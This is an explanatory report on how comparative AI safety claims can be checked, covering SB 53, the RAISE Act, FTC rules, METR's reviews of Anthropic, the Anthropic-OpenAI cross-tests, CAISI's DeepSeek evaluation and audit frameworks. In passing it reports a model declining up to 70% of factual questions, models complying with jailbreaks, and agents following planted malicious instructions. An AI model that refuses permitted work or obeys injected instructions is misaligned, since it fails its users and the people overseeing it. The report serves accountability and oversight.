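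The FTC's investigation could become the first to examine a comparison between frontier models, because both companies have published several such comparisons. An obvious candidate would be OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra had 74.7% fewer unintended outcomes than Claude Fable 5.1, which gives an exact figure, is aimed at paying customers and names a rival. But the FTC hasn't said it is examining this or any other comparison, and the incidents that prompted the investigation concern the models' behavior.

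### Laws against false statements about catastrophic risk

General advertising law covers what companies tell their customers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, also prohibits developers of frontier models from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks either.

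A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

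This definition excludes most comparative safety claims. OpenAI's 89% figure concerns mishaps such as deleted files and overshared dashboards, which rarely cost a billion dollars. The definition also excludes claims that a model is safer for teenagers, since even a large number of suicides would be spread over many separate incidents. But the law would cover a statement that a new model gives no more help with biological weapons than the last one, as well as Anthropic's rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low".

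Where the law does apply, it covers more than advertising. A false statement in a system card or an interview could break it, whether or not a technical report counts as commercial speech.

The exception covers statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest developer with careless tests would meet only the first condition. Suppose it tested its new model on 200 virology questions, found no significant difference from its last model and announced that the risk hadn't increased. It may have sincerely believed this, but the test could have missed an improvement of several percentage points, and a court might well find the announcement unreasonable.

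The FTC's reasonable basis rule is stricter than SB 53. Good faith is no defence under the FTC's rule, and a claim can violate it without being false, whereas under SB 53 the state must first show that a statement is false or misleading. SB 53 is more lenient because developers have to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk while the science is still poor, and they would write as little as possible if every honest mistake were punishable.

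Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a public finding that the company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably harm it more than the fine.

A developer that writes its own safety rules vaguely is more likely to be able to show that it kept them. In an early dispute over such wording, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

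New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets the attorney general seek penalties for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill, from June 2025, prohibited only *knowingly* false or misleading statements about the documents it required. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

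California's law does not specify a sample size, margin or confidence level for deciding whether a statement about risk was reasonable. The first court to apply the law to a claim that one model is no more dangerous than another will have to get these figures from expert witnesses, who will disagree about them.

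## What could auditors and regulators add?

An auditor could examine the evidence for a safety claim before the developer publishes the claim, and a regulator could require developers to keep that evidence available. When a court has to decide whether a claim was reasonable, expert witnesses examine the same evidence, but long after customers have relied on the claim. How much an auditor or regulator can add depends mostly on how much the developer lets them see.

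### Checking, rerunning and comparing

Outside examiners can do three quite different jobs:

| Job | Access needed | Skill needed | Independent of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the developer's arithmetic and protocol | The plan, all results, the judge's labels and a sample of responses, but not the model | Statistics, and enough knowledge of AI to recognise a weak test | The developer |
| Rerun the developer's tests | Both models in the versions tested, with the requests, settings and judge | Engineering, and knowledge of the harm in question | The developer |
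| Compare several developers' models | Every model under the same conditions, and requests that no developer has trained on | The same, for each company's software | Every developer in the comparison |

Checking a developer's evidence takes the fewest resources, and it can reveal a lot. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

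METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, but it considered the report's own evidence inadequate. The FTC's reasonable basis rule for advertisers also distinguishes between whether a claim is true and whether it has support.

This kind of review needs more than the published document. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers could also use material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the assessment would depend on.

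But a checker can't find every fault by reviewing documents. If the developer used weak attacks or gave the rival's model too few steps, the comparison may be worthless even if the arithmetic is correct. Someone then has to run the models again.

The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) describes who should independently evaluate models for the most serious risks. It defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Evaluators also need expertise in the particular risk and experience testing models. For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds, such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field.

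The developer must give these evaluators enough computing power and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal signals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It needs their permission to store or analyse what they send to the model, which makes it harder to train the next model on their questions. If an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, the developer can go ahead without an outside evaluation but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

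The Code's definition only covers dependence on the developer under evaluation, which leaves a gap for comparative claims. Read literally, it might let OpenAI evaluate Claude, since OpenAI doesn't depend on Anthropic for money or management. The definition also mentions conflict of interest policies, and a sensible policy would exclude a competitor. It would be simpler to require independence from every company whose model is being compared.

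### What an auditor's conclusion means

Assurance is an independent examiner's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, on whether a claim is supported. Financial auditors distinguish two levels. For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state with high confidence, but not as a guarantee, that the company's information is correct in all material respects. For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and states only that they found nothing to suggest the information was wrong.

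A customer could easily mistake the second for the first. An auditor who examines very little will find few problems, just as a test with three scenarios per model will show no significant difference between models.

Suppose an auditor examined OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol. For limited assurance, the auditor might recalculate the percentages, read the test plan and ask staff which runs they excluded. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also search the logs for missing runs, measure the judge's errors on each model and rerun some tasks.

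An auditor can reread a sample of responses to check how much the judge's mistakes could change the result. Suppose the developer reports 24 failures in 1,000 tasks, and the auditor rereads 300 of the 976 tasks that the judge passed. If the auditor finds no missed failures, then by the 3/*n* rule at most about 1% of the passed tasks are failures, so the test's true failure rate is no higher than about 3.4%. That is precise enough for a comparison with a model that fails 22% of the time, but not for distinguishing a failure rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%.

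Auditors also need criteria for judging a claim, and nobody has agreed criteria for "the world's most aligned model". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists could also judge the evaluators. That approach is right for questions nobody knows how to measure yet, but a claim about deleted files is precise enough to audit now.

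According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits probably won't cover most public claims that one model is safer than another, because the Illinois law resembles those of California and New York, which centre on published frameworks for catastrophic risk. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its framework has little reason to examine advertising claims about teenagers' safety or accidents in office work.

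The audits might make such claims look better supported than they are. A developer could put "independently audited" next to a failure rate that no auditor had examined. Illinois could prevent this by requiring each audit report to list the public claims it covers, or state that it covers none.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of its own alignment tests on the other's models, and published the results together on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the tests.

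Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their standing instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Which company's models were safer on one set of factual questions depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

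A developer's finding that a rival did better is fairly credible, because the developer had a reason to hide it. OpenAI also reported that its automated grader had scored some of the jailbreak results incorrectly. It warned that the comparison was not exact, because the two companies had unequal access to the models and each knew its own better. These admissions make the exercise more useful than the results table that usually accompanies a model launch, but each company still chose the tests it ran.

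The results quickly became outdated. By the day of publication, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. The exchange also depended on goodwill between competitors. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, though it said that access for safety evaluations would continue. A customer can't count on rivals repeating the exchange whenever one of them makes a safety claim.

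### Comparisons by the US government and others

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published tests comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

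CAISI's announcement gave these percentages without sample sizes or confidence intervals. That hardly matters for this result, because even with 50 independent requests per model, the interval for the difference would run from about 76 to 96 percentage points. CAISI also said that agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. This headline figure was harder to interpret because the announcement didn't include the underlying rates, which could have been 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%.

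The test conditions also differed. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers from the published parameters, but it could reach the closed American models only through their developers' services. Any filters on those services would have helped the American models, so CAISI may have compared DeepSeek's models without filters to American models with them.

CAISI is independent of the developers, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to win. The US commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. This suggests that a national agency should publish its full methods when it compares its own country's companies with foreign competitors. The figures may still be right, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models to check them. CAISI has also evaluated other Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found less capable than the leading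 American models.

Private organisations also compare AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic 2.66 points, a C+, and OpenAI 2.28, a C. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, choosing their own weights. The grades cover the companies' practices, such as whistleblowing policies and safety frameworks, and some benchmark results. Anthropic could advertise that it came first, but not that the index shows Claude to be safer than ChatGPT. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed about the gap.

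A closer model for comparing products is Euro NCAP, which has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Car makers take part voluntarily because good ratings help them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes something similar for AI. Companies would hand their internal tests to an outside organisation, which would keep the questions private, run them on many companies' models and distribute the results. Until such organisations exist, companies would agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and sign a joint report. A crash test involves a physical car, though, whereas a developer may change an AI model's filters within days of submitting it for testing.

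Voluntary comparisons can also leave out the worst performers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw partway through for any reason and could redact or anonymise its non-public information. METR sent companies the draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval. These terms probably made it easier to recruit companies, but a ranking published under them could omit any company that expected to come last.

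### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has since given a team from the evaluator METR much deeper access, which its 15 October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), calls "employee-like access". Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a caution from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

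METR publishes its own assessments and Anthropic can't veto them, according to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and METR may comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. However, Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

The first large test of such terms came on 5 November, when METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work involved the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, and a review of internal data.

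METR reported its uncertainty better than most developers do. On a composite of many benchmarks, it estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as chance. In its overall judgement, METR said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it.

The review also compared a public statement with the private report behind it. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report put the central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may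 have been accurate, but only someone with access to the private report could have known how close the estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR. Redactions on this scale would be harder to justify for a comparative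 safety claim, since counts of failures on two models reveal little about how to train one.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR, which has about 35 employees, takes no cash from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models, an arrangement Anthropic can end. SE Gyges also suspects that some of METR's grant money came indirectly from investors in Anthropic, but admits having no proof of any understanding behind the grant.

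The point about ending the arrangement is the strongest, because an evaluator who can lose access has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's record weakens the objection somewhat, since it said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the most useful evidence in November was missing. SE Gyges was also writing before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. But published reports don't show what an evaluator decided not to pursue, and a contract guaranteeing access for several years would answer the objection better than METR's good conduct.

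The November assessment was also based on records and interviews. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it didn't rerun Anthropic's tests, and it didn't examine whether Claude was safer than a competitor.

### Two proposed standards

In *What Evidence Should a Safety Claim Require?*, Whitmer, McAlister and Huberty (2026) suggest what an examiner should look for in AI tools for mental health, whose makers often advertise a single benchmark score. They divide failures into four levels of severity, from a cold or insufficient reply to knowingly enabling harm, and match them with four types of evidence, from internal tests to results in real use. Under their proposal, a company would have to state which level its claim covers and hold the evidence suited to that level.

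Two chatbots that each handle 950 of 1,000 conversations well have the same score. But if one's failures are 50 curt replies, and the other's are 45 curt replies and five sets of instructions for self-harm, few buyers would call them equally safe. Whitmer and colleagues' standard would reveal that difference. Meeting the standard is difficult, because companies can't responsibly test an unproven tool on suicidal people to collect evidence from real use. To avoid this, the proposal calls for gathering evidence in stages.

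Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, offers a scoring method for system cards and similar documents. The examiner rates how well a document supports a claim in eight categories, each from 0 to 4:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| What the claim covers | 10 |
| How harm could occur | 12 |
| Evidence about capability | 14 |
| Thresholds and what follows from crossing them | 12 |
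| Safeguards and remaining risk | 18 |
| Who made and challenged the decision | 12 |
| Openness, redactions and uncertainty | 10 |
| Monitoring and revision after release | 12 |

Each rating is divided by four and multiplied by its weight, and the results are added up, so a perfect document gets 100. Samadi adds a separate label for confidence in the evidence, because a well-organised document can rest on tests that nobody outside the company has seen. A company earns little or nothing for evidence it doesn't mention but can earn partial credit for a redaction it explains, which rewards it for admitting that it has left something out.

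Weighted totals can hide a fatal gap. A document with full marks in every other category would get 82 points even if it contained nothing about safeguards. An examiner could fix this by requiring a minimum rating in each category. As Samadi notes, the method also audits the document, not the model, so a developer that invented its numbers could score well. The method is best for deciding which claims to examine more closely.

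### What a regulator could do

A regulator has at least six options, which differ a lot in cost and in the mistakes they encourage:

| Measure | Cost | Speed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue guidance on acceptable evidence | Low | Months to write, then no delay | Developers aim for the minimum, and the advice goes out of date |
| Demand the file behind a claim | Low if the developer already holds its proof | Days or weeks | A tidy file conceals a weak test |
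| Require corrections | Low to moderate | Weeks, or longer after an appeal | Buyers have already chosen, or the regulator "corrects" a true claim |
| Order registration of tests | Moderate at first | Little delay once a standing plan exists | Developers register vague plans that nobody reads |
| Approve claims in advance | High | Probably months per claim | True claims stay unpublished |
| Publish comparisons | High | Weeks for each round | Close models appear in a false order |

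Demanding the file of evidence behind a safety claim gives a regulator the most benefit for the effort. A developer that had the evidence before making the claim can send it within days, so a three-month delay suggests that it didn't. The regulator doesn't need to examine every claim, because even a small chance of inspection gives a company a reason to keep proper records. The FTC's current investigation already includes marketing materials and safety documents.

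The EU's AI Office can also ask for such a file. Under the Code, developers have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least 10 years after a model goes on the market. They also have to record key decisions in their risk assessments. But these duties cover systemic risks, so they would produce little evidence about whether a chatbot is safer for teenagers.

Guidance makes such files easier to judge. It could explain how to handle unequal numbers of attempts, related prompts and missing runs without naming approved benchmarks, which would soon be obsolete. A developer that followed the guidance should have some protection if its result later proved wrong, but using a recommended method shouldn't excuse a claim stronger than the result supports.

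A correction should appear where the original claim did, because few people who read a sales page will open the system card. Regulators should also be careful about correcting a claim merely because a second test came out differently, since honestly run tests of different tasks can produce different results.

Registration works best when it is required only for comparative claims, so exploratory tests can go unregistered. Requiring advance approval of claims, as tobacco law does, would prevent more false claims but would usually be too slow for AI models. People might also mistake approval of a claim about one harm for official approval of the whole model.

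Publishing comparisons would help customers most directly, because customers could stop relying on the sellers' own tables, but rankings are easy to get wrong. If a regulator tests ten models on 1,000 scenarios each, and all ten have a true failure rate of 3.3%, the worst scorer will typically appear to fail about two thirds more often than the best. The worst scorer's developer could then lose customers by chance. Broad bands with confidence intervals would be fairer than individual ranks. The regulator would also need new scenarios for every round of testing.

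### Silence, fees and staff

The most serious objection to all this is that developers may publish less if their system cards become evidence against them. California and the EU already require some disclosures about catastrophic risk, but developers could easily stop volunteering other bad news. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

A **safe harbour**, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, could reduce the problem. It could cover honest mistakes in a report that included every planned result, good or bad, with the numbers of failures and trials. It shouldn't cover statements that the developer knew were false, or headline claims that the report didn't support. A company could then disclose bad results with fairly little legal risk, but would still need evidence for favourable claims. It would be hard to check that a report included every planned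 result, and registration would help with this too.

Another objection is that auditors who depend on developers for fees will go easy on them. Good evidence for this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) gave some plants a randomly chosen auditor instead, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

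Regulators could copy this for AI by collecting a fee from large developers and assigning the auditors themselves. This would be harder than for pollution, where auditors are common, because very few organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons. If regulators drew lots among three of them, they might pick one that has just worked for the developer. By refusing cash, METR removes part of the conflict of interest without a central fund, but donors then have to pay for the work.

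Small developers would bear more of the cost relative to their size. A $200,000 audit is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a year and 4% for one that earns $5 million. Illinois's audit rule applies only to large developers, and the Code lets smaller ones ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. For advertising claims, a company can also avoid the expense by claiming less, as the appeals court told POM Wonderful. A small company shouldn't get a lower standard of proof for the same claim, because dangerous advice from its chatbot can harm a teenager as much as the same advice from a large company's.

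Agencies are also short of people for this work. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to examine mainly one question at one company. A regulator that tried to repeat every developer's tests would soon fall behind. Checking files takes much less time, and rivals have a strong incentive to report suspicious claims about their products. The agency could save its few engineers for cases where the file looks sound but the result seems doubtful.

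### Can competitors agree on a test?

Shared tests would make comparisons easier, but agreements between competitors can lead to antitrust lawsuits. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

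The suit is about slowing down development, which could leave customers with worse products. An agreement to count failed runs in the same way would mostly give customers better information, so it is much easier to defend. It still carries some risk, because large developers could choose tests on which their own models do well, or make the required set-up too expensive for a smaller competitor. They could also use meetings about tests to share their release dates.

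A public body or an independent organisation could avoid most of this by setting the tests itself, taking comments from everyone and publishing the method. A 2004 US statute gives standards organisations some protection by requiring courts to weigh the benefits of their standard-setting against any harm to competition, but it doesn't extend this protection to the companies that take part. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance that allowed companies to share test methods and failure counts, but not prices or launch plans, would probably be enough for comparative safety tests.
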